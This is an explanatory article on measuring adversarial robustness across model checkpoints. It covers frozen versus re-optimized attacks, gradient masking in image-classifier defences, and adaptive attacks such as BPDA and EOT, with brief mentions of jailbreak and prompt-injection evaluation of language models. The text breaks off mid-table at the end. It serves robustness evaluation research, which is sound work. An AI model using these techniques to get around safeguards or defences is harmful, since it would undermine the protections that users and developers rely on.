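# Frozen and re-optimized attacks when comparing robustness across training checkpoints

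## What is measured when successive checkpoints are attacked

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working on inputs designed to make it fail. For an image classifier, such an input may be a photograph with pixel changes that are too small to notice but cause a wrong label. For a language model, it may be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. It may also be a prompt injection, text planted in an email or web page that diverts the model from its user's task. Researchers measure robustness by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed.

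That count applies to one version of the model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. The sequence of checkpoints from one training process is its training trajectory. Successive commercial releases count as widely spaced checkpoints.

Effective attacks are hard to find, so developers keep them. OpenAI has reported using findings from more than 70 outside experts who tested GPT-4o to build evaluations that target weaknesses in earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using data from such campaigns in repeatable, automated tests of future model updates.

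Suppose a saved set of attacks succeeds on 90% of test items at one checkpoint and on 20% at a later one. Training may have made the model harder to attack, or the attacks may fail only because they were tuned to the old weights. In the second case, an attacker who optimizes new attacks against the later checkpoint would succeed about as often as before.

### Threat models, success rates and kinds of attack

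A success rate means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker may change and see, and what resources it may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Against an image classifier, the goal might be to cause any wrong label, the knowledge might be full access to the weights, and the capability might be changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The attack budget is the limit on the attacker's queries, optimization steps or computation.

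The attack success rate is the share of test items on which the attack achieves its goal. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write it for a classifier C and an attack A, where the attacker will accept any wrong label, as

ASR = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier correctly labels the clean image xᵢ as yᵢ and mislabels the attacked version. M is the number of clean images it labels correctly, so M changes with the classifier's accuracy on clean images. The rates for two checkpoints can therefore cover different sets of images, and an evaluator comparing them has to use the same set for both.

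For language models, the success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attempt, because the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 plain requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes its output highly random, and measured an 83% success rate without any jailbreak, though they note that many of the requests were not very harmful to begin with. If an evaluator gives old attacks one try and new attacks fifty, the difference in success rates partly reflects the extra tries.

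Three kinds of test recur in what follows:

- A frozen suite is a set of attack inputs, or a trained attacker, that the evaluator fixes before the checkpoint under test exists and does not change for it.
- A re-optimized attack is the same attack algorithm run again against the checkpoint under test. The search can begin from the old attacks (a warm start) or from scratch (a cold start).
- An adaptive attack goes further: the attacker also redesigns the algorithm, its objective or its settings to suit the model or defence under test.

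Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction between direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the target itself, and transfer attacks, which are built on one model and used on another. A frozen suite is a set of transfer attacks on every checkpoint except the one it was optimized on. The success it loses as the target grows less like that checkpoint is transfer decay.

Re-optimizing an attack means rerunning the same algorithm against a new checkpoint, which is different from adapting the algorithm to a new defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published classifier defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nearly all came with tests that their designers called adaptive, but the designers had commonly reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen,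 though no single strategy would have worked on all of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that if a developer modifies a defence after an evaluation, an adaptive attack is one that takes the new version into account. If a new checkpoint includes a new defence, rerunning the old algorithm therefore produces a re-optimized attack that may be weak.

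Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than frozen ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections. A search-based attack run against the model itself succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on static tests show rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. Some of that gap may come from the choice of cases. The static rates come from 420 cases, but the adaptive rates come from 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much.

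### Worst-case vulnerability and its lower bounds

The quantity that a developer would like to know is how often an attacker could succeed in principle. Take N test items. For item i, let Aᵢ be all the inputs that the threat model allows, and let sₜ(a) be 1 if input a succeeds on checkpoint t and 0 if it fails. The worst-case vulnerability is the average over items of the best success that any allowed attack achieves:

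Vₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ max over a in Aᵢ of sₜ(a)

For a model with random outputs, s becomes the probability of success within an agreed number of tries. Carlini and colleagues give the same expression with the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, in place of success. They add that the maximum is usually intractable to compute. Measuring ordinary accuracy requires only a sample of test items, whereas computing V requires a search through every allowed input for each item.

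Evaluators therefore search part of the space. Let Fₜ be the success rate of the frozen suite on checkpoint t, and Rₜ the success rate of the re-optimized attack on the same items. Each uses one particular allowed input per item, and one input cannot do better than the best input. So

Fₜ ≤ Vₜ and Rₜ ≤ Vₜ

Both are lower bounds on vulnerability. A success proves that an item is vulnerable; a failure proves only that this input did not work.

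The bounds depend on the successes being real. Researchers usually score a language model's answers with an automatic judge, and judges err at different rates on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected scores are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts on the first system and does the reverse on the second. A new checkpoint with a new style of refusal could produce a similar difference with no change in V.

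Either F or R can be larger. One expects R to be, since the attacker has access to the current model, but a search can fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe a classifier defended by thermometer encoding, which converts pixel values into strings of ones and zeros. The classifier kept 80% accuracy under the direct attack its designers used, but only 67% under attacks carried over from a different model. The direct search was failing because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead the search to successful attacks even though such attacks exist. A redesigned attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

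If a warm start tries the old input first and keeps it when it still works, R will be at least F, apart from sampling noise. Without such a warm start, the evaluator can take the stronger of the two attack results on each item. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-item reporting for any set of attacks, and it gives a bound at least as tight as either F or R alone.

### Splitting the fall in a frozen score

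Let checkpoint 0 be the earlier one and t the later one. At each checkpoint the frozen score equals the re-optimized score minus the gap between them:

F₀ = R₀ − (R₀ − F₀)

Fₜ = Rₜ − (Rₜ − Fₜ)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

F₀ − Fₜ = (R₀ − Rₜ) + [(Rₜ − Fₜ) − (R₀ − F₀)]

The first term on the right is the part of the fall that also appears under fresh attacks. The term in square brackets is the growth in the gap between fresh and frozen attacks, which measures how much less well the old suite fits the later checkpoint.

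An invented example, in percentages:

| | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint t | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen suite, F | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Re-optimized attack, R | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Gap, R − F | 0 | 50 | |

The gap starts at zero because the first optimization run produced the frozen suite. Of the frozen suite's 70-point fall, 20 points also appear under fresh attacks, and the other 50 arise because the frozen attacks no longer fit the later checkpoint. If R is the better guide, a developer who saw only the top row would have overstated the improvement by a factor of 3.5.

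R is only a guide, however. V₀ lies somewhere between 90 and 100 and Vₜ between 70 and 100, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 10. The same subtraction as before gives

V₀ − Vₜ = (R₀ − Rₜ) + [(V₀ − R₀) − (Vₜ − Rₜ)]

The fall in R equals the fall in V only if the attack misses the same number of vulnerable items, out of the same N test items, at both checkpoints. If training makes the search less effective without removing the vulnerabilities, R falls even though V does not.

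How much this should worry a developer depends partly on what the attack budget is for. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of attack steps, and call a classifier whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner take the stricter view that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Both positions make sense, but they concern different quantities. V does not include the budget, so a checkpoint can come to need more computation to break while V stays the same. A developer who cares about that computation should plot R against budget at each checkpoint, since Dong and colleagues found that which of two models was more robust could change with the number of steps or the size of the permitted perturbation.

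Averages also hide individual items that change in opposite directions. In the invented example of 100 items, the attack may now fail on 25 items where it used to succeed, and succeed on 5 of the 10 where it used to fail. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call the second group robustness negative flips, meaning items on which the attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one, with attacks re-optimized on each. They compared seven published image classifiers on 2,000 test images and found that models more robust on average than their predecessors still failed on some images that the predecessors had withstood.

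### How the origin of a suite biases the comparison

The frozen suite described so far contains one attack for every item, including the attacks that failed. In practice, people save only the attacks that succeeded on the first checkpoint. Such a suite has a 100% success rate on that checkpoint by construction, so its success rate on later checkpoints can only be the same or lower.

With a language model, the success rate of frozen attacks can fall even if the model does not change. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 30% chance of working on any try, and an evaluator runs each once and keeps the 300 or so that worked. If the evaluator runs those prompts again on the same checkpoint, about 30% of them will succeed. The apparent 70-point gain in robustness arises because the evaluator kept only prompts that had happened to work the first time.

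Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, correct for prompts that look effective by chance. They drew 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of 150 small language models. For each model, they used half of the responses to pick the most effective tenth of the prompts, then scored the model on the other half. With this correction, a second model built from the same pretraining run (the long first phase of training on general text) broke on those prompts 0.994 times as often as the first. A model from a separate pretraining run on the same data, with the same safety training, broke 0.931 times as often.

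Nobody had made that second model any safer. The prompts came from public collections and had not been optimized on these models, and selecting the ones that succeeded was enough to produce the drop. Attacks optimized on a single checkpoint would presumably show a larger drop.

Keeping only the successful attacks also hides robustness negative flips, because the items that withstood the first checkpoint drop out of the suite. In the invented example, the evaluator would miss the 5 newly broken items. Fresh attacks do not fix this if the evaluator runs them only on the items that remain in the suite.

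Building the suite on the last checkpoint reverses the bias. If the re-optimized rates are still 90 on checkpoint 0 and 70 on checkpoint t, but attacks optimized on checkpoint t score only 40 on checkpoint 0, the frozen score rises from 40 to 70 over training. The model then seems to have become easier to attack, although the success rate of re-optimized attacks fell by 20 points.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same kind of distortion in ordinary language tests. They filtered four datasets to remove questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model, and repeated this with 18 different adversaries. Scores fell for nearly every model, but disproportionately for those that shared a pretrained base with the adversary, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of adversary. These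 were hard questions rather than attacks, but the same remedy applies. Building a suite on each checkpoint and running every suite on all of them yields a cross-checkpoint table.

### Frozen suites as regression tests

A frozen suite is still useful for checking whether a model's old failures have returned, just as software engineers rerun old tests after every change to catch the return of bugs they have already fixed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact frozen set of core tasks and previously observed failures, run automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. Comparing the results with earlier ones is meant to reveal specific breaches, such as weakened refusals or new leaks of sensitive information.

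Replaying a frozen attack is appealing in large part because it takes far fewer queries than optimizing a new one. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimize one short suffix. That is 256,000 queries, while replaying the finished attack takes one. Replaying also holds the inputs constant, so if two teams run the same test months apart, any difference beyond sampling and scoring noise comes from the model or its settings.

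Such a test gives stronger evidence of vulnerability than of robustness. If a suite that scored 2% on the last checkpoint scores 30% on this one, that is enough to show, without a new attack, that V is at least 30% on those items and that known failures have come back. A score that stays at 2% is much weaker evidence of robustness, particularly when the attacks are public. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) expects verbatim public prompts to lose effect because providers patch widely circulated attacks, but expects the underlying mechanism to still work in a newly written prompt. Its own standard uses static attacks because of cost, and so claims to establish only a minimal level of resilience.

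## Gradient masking in image-classifier defences

Re-running an attack against each checkpoint avoids stale inputs, but the new search can also fail, and a failed search looks the same as a robust model in the results. Researchers learned how often this happens between 2016 and 2020, when they broke one published image-classifier defence after another, often with small changes to attacks that the defence had seemed to stop.

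### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers work by raising the model's loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient once. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes it at the original image x with correct label y, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and shifts every pixel by the full permitted amount ε in that direction:

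x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights. FGSM works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, it changes each pixel by ε and moves the model's score by εmn. With 784 pixels and an average weight size of 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.1 moves the score by 7.84. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a shallow classifier wrong on 99.9% of images and a larger neural network wrong on 89.4%.

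FGSM relies on the loss rising in a roughly straight line all the way to the edge of the permitted region, which in a deep network it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y))]

The step size is α. If a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Attackers usually start at a random point inside the permitted region, and often repeat the search from several such points.

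In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks generated against it during training. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. The conjecture holds only if the model's gradients are useful for finding attacks, and several defences of those years made them useless for this, mostly unintentionally.

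### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. For logits z and a setting T called the temperature,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher softmax temperature T spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training one network at a high temperature, then training a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, on the probabilities the first gives for the training images. The second network classifies new images at T = 1.

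Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of an attack that alters a small number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign that the model had become smoother and less sensitive to small changes. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also withstood FGSM.

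Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a more mundane explanation. A network trained at T = 100 offsets the division by T by making its logits about 100 times larger. They measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. Suppose an ordinary network gives two labels the logits 5 and 0, so that their probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes the predicted label, but multiplying these two by 100 lowers the second probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to that probability, so it also becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

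Another version of the original attack worked on the logits directly. It failed for a different reason, since it gave changes among very unlikely labels as much weight as changes that mattered. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax and made two minor changes to how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images at T = 100, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time.

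*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that in the original tests, the attack's success rate fell steadily as the distillation temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. If these had been successive checkpoints, the model would have appeared to grow safer at each one. The modified attack worked at every temperature in that range, so the decline mostly reflected a weakness in the old attack.

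The new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded on every distilled network tested. They needed somewhat larger changes than on undistilled networks, with an average Euclidean distance of 2.2 instead of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Distillation might therefore have made a difference to an attacker limited to very small changes, though Carlini and Wagner judged the benefit to be almost nothing. They could not explain why FGSM still failed when they divided the logits by the distillation temperature T.

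### A classifier that rounds its input

The same failure fits into a single pixel. Take a classifier that rounds brightness x to the nearest tenth, r, and answers "light" if r is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The pixel starts at 0.53, which rounds to 0.5, so the answer is "light". The attacker may change x by up to ε = 0.1 and uses the loss L = −r, which rises as the rounded brightness falls. By the chain rule,

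dL/dx = (dL/dr) · (dr/dx) = −1 · 0 = 0

The second factor is zero because r is constant around almost every x. For example, changing x from 0.530 to 0.529 leaves r at 0.5. At the few exceptions, such as 0.45 and 0.55, r jumps and has no derivative. FGSM therefore adds ε · sign(0) = 0, and each of PGD's 100 steps also adds zero.

A successful attack is nevertheless within reach, since 0.44 rounds to 0.4 and gets the answer "dark". To find it, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the classifier's answer but replaces dr/dx with 1 when computing the gradient, as if rounding did nothing. The gradient is then −1, and PGD with a step size of 0.03 proceeds like this:

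| Step | Pixel x | Rounded r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.5 | light |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | light |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.5 | light |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.4 | dark |

A classifier with no rounding and a threshold of 0.45 would give the same answer as the rounding classifier for every x, and ordinary PGD would defeat it in the same three steps. If the classifier without rounding is checkpoint 0 and the rounding one is checkpoint t, the worst-case vulnerability V is 100% at both. The frozen suite reflects this correctly, because the input 0.44 still works at checkpoint t, but the success rate of re-optimized PGD on this pixel falls from 100% to 0%, which wrongly makes checkpoint t look more robust.

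### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for gradient masking in the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They took the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof, and attacked each under the threat model its designers had specified. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

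They named three ways a defence's design can make the gradient useless to an attacker. The first is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative or the arithmetic is numerically unstable. The remedy is the trick from the rounding example, which they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the real defence forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. One of the defences reduced the number of brightness levels in an image, which is a form of rounding, and computing the gradient as if that step did nothing was enough to defeat it. BPDA also broke thermometer encoding, the defence from the previous section. That classifier combined the encoding with adversarial training but was less robust than adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained it against their own weak attack,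 so it had never learned to resist a stronger one.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that behave randomly at test time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%. Averaging over ten draws per step was enough against another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network.

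Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs the image through a long loop of computation before classifying it. The loop acts like an extremely deep network, so the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large as it passes back through. An attacker can avoid computing this gradient by searching only over images that the loop would leave unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this idea on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. They found generated images that fooled the classifier, so the defence would have failed even if it had worked perfectly. The actual software projected images imperfectly, which disrupted those attacks. A second attack, using BPDA, broke the defence only partially, succeeding just 45% of the time.

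The remaining two defences used adversarial training and kept the accuracies their designers had reported. The model trained by Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. That result is far more informative than the original result for distillation, because people who had just broken seven other defences tried to improve on the published attack and could not.

### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

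According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen defences they examined. They needed no new technology, and they attributed the weakness of the earlier tests to the method used.

They first read each paper and its code to form hypotheses about why the defence might fail, then tested them. Often one or two components of a complicated defence accounted for all of its effect, and an attack on those alone was simpler and stronger. They kept their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complexity only after something simpler had failed, because simple attacks are easier to debug.

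The choice of objective mattered most. A higher value of the objective has to mean that the attack is closer to succeeding. If a defence discards images that a detector flags, an attack that maximizes only the classifier's error can reach the best possible value of its objective and still fail every time, however many steps it runs, because the detector rejects the result. Against several detectors, Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a small change to the original image that gave it the same internal representation as an ordinary image of another class. In the network's later layers, the attacked image then resembles a normal member of the wrong class.

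The attacker then tunes the number of steps and restarts, and sometimes changes the search method. On some defences, a search that used only the model's output scores worked better than one that used gradients. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is meant to destroy the gradient. It passes on only the largest signals in each layer, so tiny changes to an image switch large parts of the network on and off. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be fitted to its target. This makes a training trajectory awkward to evaluate, because a developer with fifty checkpoints would like to run the same program on all of them.

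### Signs that a search has failed

Evaluators who cannot design a new attack for every checkpoint can at least check whether their existing attack is working. Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from evaluations that had gone wrong. Many of its items compare two attacks, one of which should logically be at least as strong as the other.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Many steps succeed more often than one | A multi-step attack can take the single step and then improve on it |
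| A larger ε never lowers the success rate | The larger region contains every input in the smaller one |
| With no limit on ε, success reaches 100% | The attacker could swap in an image of another class |
| Attacks with gradients beat attacks without | Full access includes everything an outsider can see |
| Direct attacks beat transfer attacks | A transfer attack makes no use of the target's own gradients |
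| Random sampling finds nothing new | Blind search should not find what a guided search misses |
| Doubling the number of steps changes little | A search that is still improving has not finished |

A cross-checkpoint table provides the check on transfer attacks without extra experiments. If the frozen attacks succeed against a later checkpoint on even a few items where the re-optimized attack fails, the re-optimization has missed attacks that work.

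Passing the checks for gradient masking is weaker evidence than failing them. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check, and that some of the strongest known defences do not. The attacks used for comparison can also fail. Gradient-free attacks do badly on models with random behaviour, so an evaluator can conclude little from their failure on such a model. It helps to run the attack first on a similar model without the defence, or on a deliberately broken one. If it fails there, the attack is at fault.

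These comparisons need several finished attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead uses six automatic indicators to check for problems within a single run. Two concern the gradient. The first is triggered when the gradient is zero or cannot be computed, as in the rounding example. The second samples 100 points extremely close to the image and is triggered if the loss varies among them by 10% or more on average, because a gradient that changes that quickly gives no reliable direction.

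A third indicator detects a programming error. Some attacks find a successful image partway through the search but return the last image, which fails. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The fourth indicator flags attacks whose best loss is still improving noticeably in the final ten steps, which means the search stopped too early. The fifth applies to attacks that use a simplified stand-in for the defended model. It flags those that fool the stand-in but not the defended model, which means the stand-in leaves out something important. The last flags attacks that still fail when the limit on ε is removed.

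Pintor and colleagues applied these indicators to seven defences whose original tests had been flawed, using 100 images for each, and fixed the attacks accordingly. Accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All. For one ensemble of networks, it fell from 48% to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 10. An adversarially trained control model triggered no indicators, and its accuracy stayed at 48%.

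They also tested six newer, well-regarded robust models. The unlimited attack failed on some images for every model, and they called the models' published evaluations unreliable. That seems a little strong, because they checked only ten images per model and did not show that a better attack lowers accuracy within the normal limit. They do state clearly that an absence of warnings does not prove robustness.

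### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) tried to build a test that needed no tuning. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss. Their version of PGD starts with large steps. When too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

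They also replaced the loss. For a correctly classified image whose three largest logits are z₁, z₂ and z₃ in descending order, the new loss is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of −2/4 = −0.5, and logits of 500, 300 and 100 give the same loss, −200/400 = −0.5. Inflating the logits, as defensive distillation does, therefore leaves this loss unchanged.

Croce and Hein's package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn: the improved PGD with each of two losses, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and one that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

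Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They fixed the datasets and the limits on ε, and ran the evaluations themselves. AutoAttack searches for new inputs against every model, so a leaderboard score comes from a re-optimized attack with a standard algorithm. To make scores comparable, they excluded models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random behaviour, and models that run an optimization loop before producing an output. These exclusions match the three kinds of masking in the ICLR study almost exactly.

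Re-tests by Pintor and colleagues show that improved PGD attacks can still make defences look more robust than they are. On k-Winners-Take-All, accuracy was 35% and 28% under the two improved PGD attacks, but 9% under the repaired attack. On a defence that compresses images, which the two PGD attacks could target only through a substitute, accuracy was 51% and 70%, compared with about 1% under the repaired attack.

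RobustBench invites adaptive attacks even on the models it admits, and lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Croce and colleagues wanted to stop designers from building defences specifically to beat AutoAttack. The leaderboard also flags entries that may need a closer look. According to Pintor and colleagues, it flags an entry when the gradient-free attack does better than the gradient-based ones, which is one of the checks in the table above. For the top three entries shown in the original paper, the best known attack lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points from the AutoAttack score. This small difference is reassuring for adversarially trained models of a familiar kind, though the lower figures came from the models' own designers.

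A developer comparing checkpoints can reasonably use a standard attack if the architecture stays the same and the checks find no gradient masking at any checkpoint. A checkpoint that adds an input filter, a detector or randomness would fall outside RobustBench's rules and needs an attack designed for it.

### Automated evaluation since 2025

*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench still leaves some cases out. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, describes work on gradient masking as still evolving and finds no unified method that handles all of deterministic models, randomized models, models that combine text with images, and agents.

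Language models might take over some of the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published defences. The agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code, or 21% with a stronger language model. The gap between exercises and research code suggests that much of the work is understanding someone else's code. These results date from March 2025, and language models have become far better at programming since, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

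Current papers vary in how carefully they apply the old checks for gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from random samples, and reports masking in only one type of model. It used 16 samples per estimate for most models and 32 for one type. Estimates this rough would probably make the attack weaker than PGD even where masking somewhat impaired PGD, so the negative results are weaker evidence than the one positive result.

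*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that distorts a model's output scores to mislead attackers who estimate gradients from them. It held up better than two rival defences against the stronger of two adaptive attacks. One of the attacks, EOT, averages away randomness, but according to the paper, averaging cannot remove a bias that is the same every time. Both attacks still optimized the distorted scores, so an attacker who modelled the distortion and subtracted it would be a harder test.

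The same mistake has turned up in research on privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attackers who reconstruct a model's training images. Researchers had been using fixed attacks and settings to test defences that alter gradients, and simple adaptive changes let the attacks recover substantially more of the private data.

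Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that adaptive testing of defences was in a worse state for language models than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Part of the difficulty is that an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but cannot slightly change a word or word fragment in a prompt, so gradients are a rougher guide. People are also good at inventing jailbreaks, whereas nobody designs pixel perturbations by hand. Nasr and colleagues therefore want human attackers included in any thorough evaluation, which makes the evaluation slower and harder to repeat identically on each checkpoint.

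The checks that depend on ε have no direct equivalent for free-form text. Other checks carry over with little change. More queries should not lower the success rate, and a fresh attack should not do worse than older prompts. An evaluator can also run the attack first on a model known to be easy to jailbreak, and distrust the attack if it fails there.

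## Single-step adversarial training and false gains within one run

Many of the defences in the previous section masked their gradients through an added component, such as rounding or random resizing. A network without such a component can also begin to mask its gradients partway through training. This sometimes happens when developers train a model against an attack that takes little compute. If they then test every checkpoint by rerunning that attack, measured robustness jumps just as real robustness disappears.

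### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Here Δ contains every perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximization is an attack on the current weights θ, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. Developers can't compute the exact maximum in practice, so they use the perturbation that an attack algorithm finds.

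That attack has to run again for every batch, the small group of images used for one weight update. Training against PGD with N steps is typically about N times slower than ordinary training, which makes FGSM's single step attractive. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in 12 minutes with FGSM and in 69 minutes with seven-step PGD, using the same techniques to speed up both.

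FGSM solves the inner problem exactly if the loss is linear across the permitted region, but nothing in the formula keeps the loss linear. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that training against a single-step attack can therefore reach a low training loss in two ways. The model may become robust to every permitted change, or its loss may become so curved near each image that the single step finds only weak attacks while strong ones still exist.

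### Catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues set ε to 8/255, or eight levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. They trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set, and started each FGSM step at the clean image. The finished model labelled 85.18% of clean test images correctly, but it labelled 0.00% correctly under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

The model had been more robust earlier in training. In another version, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. That model kept 38.86% accuracy under the full attack. They named the collapse catastrophic overfitting and observed that it takes only a couple of epochs.

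Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked both attacks through a similar run, with the same dataset and ε. The collapse came around epoch 23:

| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Error under FGSM | 56.5% | 13.3% |
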